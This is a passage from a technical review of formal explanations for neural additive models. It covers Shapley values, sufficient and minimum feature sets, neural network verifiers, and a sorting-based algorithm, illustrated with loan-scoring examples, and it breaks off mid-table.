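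Each feature's curve provides both a global and a local explanation. The whole curve shows how the model treats the feature for everyone, and its height at one person's value is the feature's contribution to that person's prediction. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes each function as a lookup table, where the model looks up one number per feature and adds them. InterpretML adds the same variable to the score that it displays as the local explanation.

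Sorting the contributions by size shows which features mattered most for one person. For a high-scoring applicant in the FICO data, the main factors were an average account age of 235 months and an entirely unused credit limit. For a low-scoring applicant, they were having 57 credit agreements and still owing 68% of the original amount on instalment loans.

To rank features globally, Agarwal and colleagues average the absolute size of each feature's centred contribution over the training data. This ranking can differ a great deal from the ranking for a single prediction. For example, a rare illness may dominate the prediction for the few patients who have it and still rank near the bottom globally.

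Neither ranking shows how robust a decision is to changes in the features. In an example from FICO's home-equity loan data, Bassan and colleagues describe a prediction that small changes in either of two features would reverse, even though a third feature seems to determine it by itself.

### Contributions and Shapley values

SHAP, the post-hoc method described earlier, assigns each feature a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. When a NAM's features are independent, a short calculation gives each feature's Shapley value for the model's score without sampling.

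Let v(S) be the average score when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the data. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

This amounts to revealing the applicant's features one at a time in random order and averaging the change in v when feature i's turn comes. In an additive model, v(S) has a simple form. The features in S contribute fⱼ(xⱼ). If features are independent, fixing some of them tells us nothing about the others, so each of the others contributes its overall average, E[fⱼ]:

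v(S) = β₀ + Σ_{j in S} fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ_{j not in S} E[fⱼ]

Adding feature i to S replaces E[fᵢ] with fᵢ(xᵢ) and changes nothing else. The difference is therefore the same for every S:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ]

The weights in the formula add up to 1, so φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ]. If the curve is centred, E[fᵢ] is zero and the Shapley value equals the contribution fᵢ(xᵢ). The loan applicant's Shapley values are therefore 0.4, 1.2, 1.9, −0.5 and −0.5. Shapley values always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, which is 2.5 here.

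*Additive Models Explained*, by Bassan and colleagues, contains the same derivation, but its final formula has an extra factor of 1/n. This is a slip, since it would make the applicant's values add up to 0.5. It does not affect the paper's conclusions about how hard the values are to compute.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) generalize a result they trace to the paper that introduced SHAP. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Bordt and von Luxburg extend this to curves and show that interventional SHAP does not need independence. It varies the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so it recovers the contributions however the features are related. They also tested Kernel SHAP, the standard approximation, on an additive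 model trained on US census data. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

Observational SHAP instead averages over cases that match the known features, so it needs the features to be independent to recover the model's contributions. Suppose two features are always equal, either both 1 or both −1 with equal probability, and the model's score equals the second feature. For a case where both are 1, knowing either feature raises the average score from 0 to 1, and learning the other adds nothing. Observational SHAP therefore gives each feature a Shapley value of one half, even though the model ignores the first. Interventional SHAP gives 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second, which are their contributions in the model.

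For other models, Shapley values do compress information. Bordt and von Luxburg show that if a model has a term for a pair of features, each feature's Shapley value includes half of that term's value. A feature's Shapley value then depends on the other features, so no single curve can display it. A NAM has no terms shared between features, so running SHAP on its score gives a user no more information than the centred curves.

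### Why the argument fails for labels

The derivation relies on feature i changing v(S) by the same amount whichever set S it is added to. This is no longer true when the output is the label, because v(S) is then the probability that the score is at least zero, and that probability is not a sum of per-feature terms.

Two independent features are enough to show it. Feature A contributes 2 or −2 with equal probability, and feature B contributes 1 or −1. An applicant has the favourable value of both. The table gives the average score with an intercept of 0, and the share of cases in class 1 with two different intercepts:

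| Features fixed | Average score (β₀ = 0) | Share in class 1 (β₀ = 0) | Share in class 1 (β₀ = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For the score, fixing A always adds 2 and fixing B always adds 1, so those are the Shapley values. For the label, with an intercept of 0, A alone decides the outcome, so its Shapley value is 1/2 and B's is 0, even though B adds 1 to the score. With an intercept of −2, the applicant needs both features. Fixing A then adds 1/4 if B is unknown and 1/2 if B is known, which averages to 3/8, and B also gets 3/8. Both models have the same curves, but changing the intercept makes A and B equally important for the label.

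A feature's Shapley value for the label depends on the intercept and on how all the other contributions combine, so it can be #P-hard to compute even when the value for the score is easy to compute. Probabilities have a similar problem because the sigmoid is not additive. Anyone comparing SHAP values with a NAM's curves should first check that the SHAP values were computed for the score.

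## Minimal sufficient explanations and their cost in ordinary networks

A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction even if the other features change within an agreed range. In the first loan example, income and debt form such a set. The definition applies to any classifier, but researchers developed most methods for finding these sets on ordinary neural networks, where finding small sets takes a lot of computation.

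### Two ways for an explanation to be small

Take an input x with n features, and let f(x) be the class that the network predicts for it. The perturbation region contains every input whose features all lie within ε of their values in x:

B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i }

A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x) that has x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S

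A set of features S is sufficient if fixing those features keeps the prediction the same however the others vary within the allowed region. The set of all features is always sufficient. If the empty set is sufficient, no change within the region alters the prediction. Early work let the free features take any value, but Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* that this can make explanations too coarse to be useful. If changes to the free features are instead limited to a chosen ε, the guarantee holds only for that ε, so a set that is sufficient for changes of up to 5% may fail at 10%.

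Short explanations are more informative, and the literature has two standards for them:

- S is subset-minimal if it is sufficient and removing any single feature makes it insufficient.
- S is a minimum explanation if it is sufficient and |S| ≤ |T| for every sufficient set T.

A toy network with three features shows the difference. Its score is

x₁ + max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5

The input is (1, 1, 1) and ε is 1, so each free feature can range from 0 to 2. The score is 1.5, which gives class 1. Raising a feature never lowers the score, so the worst case is when every free feature is 0.

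| Fixed features | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | −0.5 | No |
| 3 | −0.5 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | Yes |

Features 2 and 3 form a subset-minimal explanation, since neither is sufficient alone. But feature 1 is sufficient by itself, so it is the minimum explanation. In a network with 100 features whose second term needs all of features 2 to 100, one subset-minimal explanation has 99 features, while the minimum still has one.

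In additive models, a subset-minimal explanation can also be larger than the smallest sufficient one. For the applicant in the earlier four-feature loan example, income, credit history and age form a subset-minimal explanation, although income and debt alone are sufficient.

To check that a sufficient set of features is subset-minimal, it is enough to test removing each feature on its own, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues show in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that this test can fail when the prediction only has to hold with some probability. In one of their trees, the prediction is certain with all three features fixed, holds in half of cases with one or two fixed, and holds in five eighths of cases with none fixed. If the required level is five eighths, removing any single feature makes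 the full set insufficient, but the set is still not minimal because the empty set is sufficient.

### How a verifier checks a set

A verification query consists of a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output that describes a failure. An input that meets both conditions is a counterexample. To check whether features 2 and 3 are sufficient in the toy network, the query is:

- Input: x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 and 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2.
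- Output: the score is below 0.

Proving that no such input exists proves sufficiency, so each check takes one query. With more than two classes, the verifier has to rule out every class other than the predicted one. Wu and colleagues start with the highest-scoring of these, since it is the most likely to overtake the predicted class. If it can, the verifier doesn't need to test the rest. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, this ordering reduced the average time per explanation from 439 to 399 seconds.

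Most verifiers start with bound propagation, which carries ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Suppose a network with one input has the score

1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

and x can vary from −1 to 1. Each maximum lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation gives a lowest score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5. The calculation is too pessimistic because it lets both maxima equal 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

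Two remedies work here. One is to bound each unit by a straight line in x instead of a constant. On this range, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms, so the two maxima total at most 1 and the score is at least 0.5.

The other remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately. If x is 0 or more, the second maximum is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If x is 0 or less, the first maximum is 0 and the same bound holds. In larger networks, the verifier keeps splitting the cases it cannot settle, usually by assuming a ReLU unit is on in one case and off in the other. Each split can double the number of cases, so verification can take exponential time.

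Bound propagation alone is incomplete. Whatever it proves is true, but when the bounds are too loose, it returns neither a proof nor a counterexample. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. PyRAT, one of the tools in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, is complete for ReLU networks, according to its developers. Users set a time limit, so even a complete verifier sometimes returns no answer.

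The leading verifier is α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The α part adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make the final bound as tight as possible, and the β part builds each branch's on-or-off assumptions into the bounds. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won again in 2026, ahead of 12 other tools. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

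These proofs have a small gap because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs on a computer that rounds. Near the decision boundary, the class the network computes can differ from the one the verifier proved. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

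### Greedy deletion

The standard way to find a subset-minimal explanation is greedy deletion:

1. Start with S containing all n features.
2. Pick a feature in S that has not come up yet, and have the verifier check whether S is still sufficient without it.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, remove the feature. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

This procedure takes n queries. One pass over the features is enough because S only shrinks, and a feature that could not be removed from a larger S cannot be removed from a smaller one. The procedure also works on a NAM, where it serves as a baseline for methods that exploit additivity.

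The result depends on the order in which features are tested. In the toy network, testing them in the order 1, 2, 3 removes feature 1, because features 2 and 3 are sufficient, but then both of those must stay. Testing them in the order 2, 3, 1 removes features 2 and 3 and leaves only feature 1. Both runs use three queries and give subset-minimal results, but the first result has twice as many features as the second.

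Queries tend to get harder as the procedure runs, since each removal frees another feature and enlarges the set of inputs the verifier must cover. If the verifier runs out of time, the procedure keeps the feature being tested. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may not be subset-minimal.

Verifiers have improved enough to make hundreds of queries feasible for some networks. In *Formal XAI*, Bassan says the largest networks they could handle had under 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023–2025, but that they still cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

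### Why the minimum is harder

Proving that a 15-feature explanation is the smallest possible requires showing that no set of 14 features is sufficient. With 30 features, there are 145,422,675 such sets. At one second per query, checking them all would take more than four and a half years.

Counterexamples can shorten the search. If changing debt and age together reverses a decision, every sufficient explanation must include debt or age, which rules out many sets. In the worst case, exponentially many sets still remain.

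Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, explain why no clever search is likely to avoid this. They compared two questions across three kinds of model:

| Model | Is this set sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer linear classifier | Easy | Easy |
| Decision tree | Easy | NP-complete |
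| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

"Easy" means solvable in time polynomial in the size of the model, and "complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. For a decision tree, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is easy, and so is greedy deletion, but finding a smallest sufficient set is still NP-complete, so the search can be hard even when the checks are not. For a ReLU network, both the search and the checks are hard.

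The proof for networks works because ReLU units can act as logic gates. In the toy network, the term max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1) is an AND gate when its inputs are 0 or 1, since it outputs 1 only when both are 1. Networks can therefore encode any logical circuit, which makes finding short explanations as hard as a problem about logical formulas that was already known to be Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The proof uses binary features and needs networks with only a few layers.

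A verifier plays roughly the role of an NP oracle. If polynomially many queries always sufficed to find the smallest sufficient explanation, polynomially many NP queries would also solve any Σ₂ᴾ problem, which most researchers think impossible. Known methods need exponentially many queries in the worst case, though this argument does not prove that every method must. Most work on general networks therefore aims for subset-minimal explanations and tries to find them faster.

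### Better orders and batches

Wu and colleagues improved greedy deletion with VeriX+. It chooses the order by freeing one feature at a time and using bound propagation to calculate how low the predicted class's output could fall. It then tries to remove the features with the smallest effect first. This ordering takes little computation because it needs only quick bounds, and it leaves the influential features for last, when a few of them may be enough to guarantee the prediction.

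VeriX+ also tests features in batches. It splits the remaining features in half and checks whether it can free one half at once. If so, a single query replaces many. If not, it splits that half again. This gives the same explanation as testing the features one by one in the same order. It takes two queries in the best case and roughly one and a half times as many as plain deletion in the worst case.

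The table compares VeriX+ with its predecessor, VeriX, on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). Each digit image has 784 pixels, and each of the other images has 1,024. Explanation sizes are average numbers of pixels.

| Network | VeriX size | VeriX time (s) | VeriX+ size | VeriX+ time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 |
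| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 614.9 | 333.6 | 149.7 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 438.0 | 465.8 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617.0 | 553.5 | 371.1 |

The better order makes the explanations smaller, and batching accounts for most of the time saved. But these networks are tiny. The fully connected MNIST network has 20 hidden units, compared with 160 for each feature in a standard NAM. The explanations are also long, and on CIFAR-10 they include roughly half the image. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether size is the best measure of an explanation's quality.

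The size of an explanation depends on the network as well as the method. When Wu and colleagues trained the fully connected MNIST network to resist adversarial changes, its average explanation for correctly classified digits shrank from 177 to 128 pixels.

### Working on a smaller network first

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation each query needs by shrinking the network. They merge hidden units that behave similarly and replace exact outputs with ranges wide enough to cover the error. Any set sufficient for the merged network is therefore also sufficient for the original.

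They illustrate this with a network that has three inputs, three hidden units and two classes, simplifying how the merged ranges are calculated. With features 2 and 3 fixed and all hidden units merged into one, class 2's output lies between 31 and 59 and class 1's between 12 and 28. The ranges do not overlap, so class 2 must win. With only feature 3 fixed, class 2's range is 17 to 59 and class 1's is 4 to 28. These ranges overlap, so the merged network does not prove that class 2 wins.

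The method then runs the merged network's counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If it does not, the counterexample came from the merging, and the method separates some of the merged units. In the example, separating one unit narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that feature 3 alone is sufficient.

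Given enough time, this process reaches the same explanation as greedy deletion in the same order. The process reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 on GTSRB. The difference is clearest when time is short, and after 100 seconds on MNIST, its explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for deletion on the full network.

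Sampling is far faster but unreliable. Anchors, a popular method that picks features by testing random variations, took about a second or less per image. Bassan and colleagues found that its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the GTSRB images and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

### Freeing many features at once

Separate checks cannot show that it is safe to free several features together. In the toy network, freeing feature 1 is safe and so is freeing feature 2, but freeing both can reverse the prediction. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, avoid this problem with linear bounds. For two classes, bound propagation gives

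rival's lead ≤ b + sum of cⱼ over the free features j

Here b bounds the rival's lead when every feature keeps its value, and cⱼ is the most that freeing feature j can add to the bound. If the right-hand side is zero or less, freeing all those features at once is safe. The linear bound is a sum with one term per feature, even though the network may combine features in complicated ways. FAME can therefore free the features with the smallest cⱼ first and stop before the total exceeds zero.

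The bounds are loose when many features can change, so FAME first calculates them for a region where only a limited number can. After freeing each batch of features, it recalculates the bounds and looks for more to free. The resulting explanation is sufficient, but loose bounds can leave unnecessary features in it. A final run of VeriX+ removes them.

| Network | VeriX+ alone: size | Time (s) | FAME, then VeriX+: size | Time (s) |
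|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations, but on the fully connected GTSRB network its explanations were about 6% larger. Their figures for VeriX+ also differ from those of Wu and colleagues, even though both papers used the same networks and ε. On the fully connected MNIST network, for example, the average explanation size was 280 pixels in one paper and 180 in the other. Comparisons within each table are therefore more reliable than comparisons between tables.

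FAME also produced explanations for a network with five convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round of freeing removed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds removed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. The full procedure adds another removal step, yet the paper reports a lower average of 241 for it and does not explain the difference. Because VeriX+ could not finish on this network, nobody knows how many of the remaining pixels are unnecessary.

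## Why additivity turns the search into sorting

FAME can free many features at once because it replaces the network with a bound that is a sum of one term per feature. The bound is loose because the network is not such a sum. A NAM's score is already a sum of per-feature terms, so the same calculation is exact, and ranking the features is enough to find a smallest sufficient set.

### The budget condition

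Suppose a NAM outputs class 1 for an input x, and each feature can move up to ε from its current value whatever the others do. If the features in S stay fixed, the lowest score in this region is

β₀ + Σ_{i in S} fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ_{i not in S} min fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

Each minimum covers only the allowed values of one feature. The minima can be taken separately because each free feature appears in only one term, and all the free features can take their worst values at the same time. In an ordinary network, the worst value of one feature can depend on the values of the others.

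The worst-case drop of feature i is the most that this feature alone can take off the score:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − min fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

It is never negative, since leaving the feature where it is costs nothing. The lowest score is therefore the current score minus the drops of the free features, and S is sufficient exactly when

Σ_{i not in S} Δᵢ ≤ score

For class 1, the drops Δᵢ of the free features can total at most the score. For class 0, Δᵢ is the most that feature i can raise the score, and the total must be strictly less than the score's distance from zero, because a score of exactly zero gives class 1. For a numerical prediction, the user chooses how far it may fall, and that amount replaces the score as the limit.

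The five-feature loan model gave an applicant a score of 3.0. Suppose the drops are as follows:

| Feature | Contribution | Worst-case drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Age | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2. Income | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3. Length of credit history | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 4. Existing debt | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5. Recent credit applications | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The drops total 7.0, so if every feature can vary, the score can fall to −4.0 and the bank might reject the application. To guarantee approval, the free features' drops must total at most 3.0.

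A contribution compares the applicant with the average past applicant, while a drop compares her with versions of herself that have nearby feature values. Age adds only 0.4 to her score, but its drop is large because the age curve in this invented model has a deep dip close to 41. Centring can change every contribution in the table but none of the drops, because a constant added to a curve cancels when one point on the curve is subtracted from another.

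### Why the largest drops come first

A shopper who wants as many items as possible on a set budget should buy the cheapest first. Similarly, the way to free as many features as possible is by freeing those with the smallest drops first, which leaves the features with the largest drops fixed.

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues prove this by an exchange argument. Take a sufficient set S that contains feature i but not feature j, where j has at least as large a drop as i. Now fix j and free i instead. The total drop of the free features changes by

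Δᵢ − Δⱼ ≤ 0

so it still fits the budget, and the new set is sufficient too. (The printed proof has a sign reversed at this step, but the conclusion holds when the features vary independently.)

Repeating the exchange turns any sufficient set of k features into the k features with the largest drops, so if those are not sufficient, no other set of k features is. No smaller set can be sufficient either, because fixing fewer features only adds to the total drop. The minimum size is therefore the smallest k for which the top k features pass the budget condition. If the model in the earlier example of 30 features were a NAM, we could rule out every explanation of 14 features by checking only the 14 with the largest drops.

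For the loan applicant, freeing features in order from smallest drop to largest gives running totals of 0.4, 1.0, 2.5 and 4.5. Only the first three features fit the budget, so the remaining two, age and income, are a minimum explanation. With both fixed, the score cannot fall below 0.5.

Fixing age and credit history also guarantees approval. The free features can then lower the score by at most 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.0, which brings it to exactly zero, still an approval. A minimum explanation need not be unique, but sorting finds one with the largest remaining margin. This margin is useful in practice because rounding could reverse a prediction that sits exactly on the boundary. The explanation found by sorting leaves out credit history, even though it makes the largest contribution of any feature. Both minimum explanations include age, which contributes much less.

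Greedy deletion can miss both. If it tests the features in the order of the table, it frees age first and uses up most of the budget:

| Feature tested | Total drop with this feature free | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.5 | Free |
| Income | 4.5 | Keep |
| Credit history | 4.0 | Keep |
| Debt | 3.1 | Keep |
| Recent applications | 2.9 | Free |

The resulting explanation is income, credit history and debt. Freeing any of the three would exceed the budget, so the set is subset-minimal, but it is one feature larger than necessary. The same procedure finds a minimum explanation if it tests the features in order of increasing drop. VeriX+ uses a similar order for ordinary networks, where it often helps but does not guarantee a minimum explanation.

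The toy network from the previous section, with the score x₁ + max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5, shows why. Lowering any one feature from 1 to 0 reduces the score by 1, so sorting the features by the size of the drop cannot separate them. Yet only feature 1 is sufficient alone. Lowering features 2 and 3 together still reduces the score by only 1, because the maximum cannot go below zero, whereas lowering feature 1 with either of them reduces it by 2.

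Sorting also relies on every feature counting equally towards the size of the explanation. If a bank preferred some features to others and gave each a penalty, it would want the sufficient set with the lowest total penalty. Finding that set is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard even when the drops are known exactly.

The proof needs only the order of the drops to decide which features to fix first. A program can therefore bound each curve's minimum instead of computing it exactly, as long as the bounds are tight enough to rank the features and a verifier checks that the chosen set is sufficient.

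### The features must vary independently

Bassan and colleagues define the perturbation region more generally than the budget condition allows. Their definition accepts any ℓp ball, meaning all inputs x′ with

(Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

When p is infinite, the left-hand side is the largest change in any single feature, so the region is a box and each feature can vary within its own range, whatever the others do. When p is 2, the left-hand side is the ordinary straight-line distance, so how far one feature can move depends on how far the others move. If one feature moves by the full ε, the others cannot move at all.

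Separate minima then no longer add up, because the free features may be unable to reach their worst values together. Sorting can fail as a result. The paper gives no example of this, but a small one is easy to construct. Suppose a NAM has a score of 1.5 and three features whose curves stay flat and then fall almost vertically, as a steep ReLU network can:

- Feature a loses 1.0, but only at a distance of ε.
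- Feature b loses 0.9 at a distance of 0.1ε.
- Feature k loses 1.0 at a distance of 0.99ε.

For two features to lose their full amounts together in an ℓ2 ball, the squares of their distances must total no more than ε².

| Fixed feature | Squared distances for both losses | Greatest loss | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01ε² + 0.98ε² = 0.99ε² | 1.9 | No |
| b | ε² + 0.98ε² = 1.98ε² | 1.0 | Yes |
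| k | ε² + 0.01ε² = 1.01ε² | 1.0 | Yes |

Feature b is sufficient alone. Feature a has a larger drop, so the exchange argument implies that a is sufficient too, but it is not. Fixing a leaves b and k free, and b needs so little room that both can cause their full drops. If the tie between a and k is broken in favor of a, taking features from the top of the ranking selects a and k, twice as many features as necessary.

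The propositions in the paper are therefore too broad as stated. This does not affect its experiments, which use a box around normalised inputs. An explanation computed for a box is also sufficient for any ℓp ball with the same ε, since the ball lies inside the box, but it is no longer guaranteed to be the smallest sufficient set.

The sides of the box can have different lengths. A bank could let age vary by two years and income by 10%, and the proof would still hold. The bank could not require applicants with longer credit histories to be older, because the range of one feature would then depend on another. A box without this requirement still covers every realistic applicant, but it also covers impossible ones, so the explanation may be longer than necessary.

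### Several classes mean several budgets

A two-class model has one decision boundary and one ranking of the features. When there are more than two classes, the predicted class has a separate margin over each of the others. Each margin is the difference between two additive scores, so it is also additive, and sorting the features finds the smallest set that keeps the predicted class's score above that of the other class.

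Bassan and colleagues also propose explaining why the predicted class beats all its rivals at once by subtracting the highest rival score from the predicted class's score. The highest of several sums is generally not a sum of one-feature terms, so the proof does not cover this case. A set of features has to satisfy a separate budget for each rival, and a feature that matters against one rival may not matter against another.

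Suppose the predicted class leads each of two rivals by 3.1, and the features can reduce those leads by these amounts:

| Feature | Drop in lead over rival A | Drop in lead over rival B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Sorting picks two features, feature 1 against A and feature 2 against B. But fixing feature 3 alone limits each loss to 3.0 and protects both leads. Ranking features by their drop against either rival alone would not put feature 3 first. When the number of classes can grow, the problem includes hitting set, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest items that include at least one from each of several lists. For a multiclass NAM, sorting gives a minimum explanation against each rival separately, but not against all of them together.

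### Linear models have the same structure

Before the sorting argument was applied to NAMs, Barceló and colleagues used it for linear classifiers with binary inputs. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) attributes a proof to them and an earlier sketch to João Marques-Silva's group.

A binary feature has only one other value, so its drop follows from its weight. In an example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, a model outputs class 1 when the weighted sum of five features is at least 5. For the input below, the sum is 6, which leaves a budget of 1.

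| Feature | Value | Weight | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Features 2 and 5 can vary freely, because changing either would only raise the sum. Changing any of the others would lower the sum by more than the budget, so the minimum explanation is features 1, 3 and 4. Feature 3 currently adds nothing to the sum, but it has the second-largest drop because switching it on would subtract 3.

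A minimum explanation can still be long, because a sufficient explanation must cover the worst case, even when that case is extremely rare. In another of their examples, a model has 1,000 features, all equal to 1. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others each have a weight of 1, and the sum must reach 1,250. Every minimum explanation contains the first feature and 250 of the others, 251 in all. If only the first feature is fixed and the others are set at random, the prediction still stays the same with a probability of at least 0.999999.

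For these linear models, sorting also works when the prediction only has to stay the same with some chosen probability, if every free feature has the same chance of being 1. In the five-feature example, fixing features 1 and 3 keeps the class the same for seven eighths of the possible inputs, more than fixing any other pair does.

A NAM has the same additive structure, but its drops are harder to find. A curve can reach its minimum anywhere in the allowed range, so checking the two ends is not enough. Bassan and colleagues show that a one-input ReLU network can encode a hard logical problem in its highest or lowest value. Additivity removes the search over sets of features, but not the potentially hard search within each curve.

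### Monotonic networks have the opposite difficulty

In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the prediction. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to check whether fixing a set of features guarantees the predicted class. The check runs the model twice, once with all the other features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every input in between.

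Their example is a grading model in which a student's mark is the higher of a weighted average (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework) and the mark for an optional project. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project gets an A, which requires at least 9. The grade can drop to C if the quiz mark falls to zero, and to E if the exam mark does. With both fixed, the mark cannot fall below 9 whatever the homework and project marks are, so the quiz and exam marks explain the A. Greedy deletion finds this explanation with two runs per feature and needs no verifier.

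Finding the smallest explanation can be harder, because monotonic features can still interact. In *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) prove that the problem is NP-complete for monotonic networks whose units output either 0 or 1. They also claim that it becomes easy with continuous units such as ReLUs. Their method starts with every feature at its worst value, ranks the features by how much restoring each one alone would help, and restores them in that order until the network makes its original prediction again.

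That second claim is wrong. Its proof treats the relative influence of two features as constant throughout the network, although different hidden units can weight them differently. A small monotonic network is enough to break the method:

2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ − 1.5

Suppose all four features are 1 and can fall to 0. Features 1 and 2 are sufficient together because they keep the score at 0.5 or more. But restoring either one alone does nothing, so the method ranks both below features 3 and 4 and fixes all four.

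No other ranking rule is likely to make the claim true. Suppose each person in a network has a feature, and each pair of friends has a unit max(0, xᵢ + xⱼ − 1). If all the features start at 1 and those that aren't fixed can fall to 0, the lowest possible sum of the units is the number of friendships among the people whose features are fixed. If the threshold is k(k − 1)/2, then k features are sufficient only if those k people are all friends with one another. Finding such a group is the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

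NAMs and monotonic networks are therefore easy in different places:

| Model | Checking a set | Finding a smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, binary inputs | Add known drops | Sort the drops |
| Monotonic network | Run the model twice | NP-hard |
| NAM with two classes, in a box | Bound each free feature's curve | Sort the drops |
| Ordinary ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

If each curve in a NAM only rose or only fell, its minimum over any interval would lie at one end. Two evaluations per feature would then give every drop exactly, and the search would only require sorting the drops. However, this restriction would rule out real patterns such as the FICO curve for credit use, which rises and then falls.

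## The two-stage algorithm and how many queries it needs

Sorting the features requires only the order of their worst-case drops, not their exact sizes. The algorithm in Bassan and colleagues' *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* therefore has two stages. Stage one bounds each drop just tightly enough to rank the features. Stage two uses a verifier to find how many features from the top of the ranking must stay fixed.

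### Stage one: ranking the features

Suppose the model outputs class 1. For each feature i, the program does the following:

1. Use bound propagation to find a lower bound αᵢ and an upper bound βᵢ on the curve over the allowed values. Set l = αᵢ and u = βᵢ, so the curve's minimum lies between l and u.
2. Take the midpoint m = (l + u)/2 and ask the verifier whether the curve stays at or above m over the whole range.
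3. If it does, raise l to m. If the verifier finds a counterexample, lower u to m.
4. Convert the result into an interval for the drop, from fᵢ(xᵢ) − u to fᵢ(xᵢ) − l. Stop if this interval overlaps no other feature's interval. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Each query halves the interval. Because every curve has its own network, the program can process all features in parallel. For class 0, it searches for the highest point of each curve instead of the lowest.

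The five-feature loan model shows how quickly this can settle the order. The starting intervals below are invented. They begin at zero because the applicant's current value is allowed, so the minimum contribution cannot be higher than her current one.

| Feature | True drop | Start | After 1 query | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
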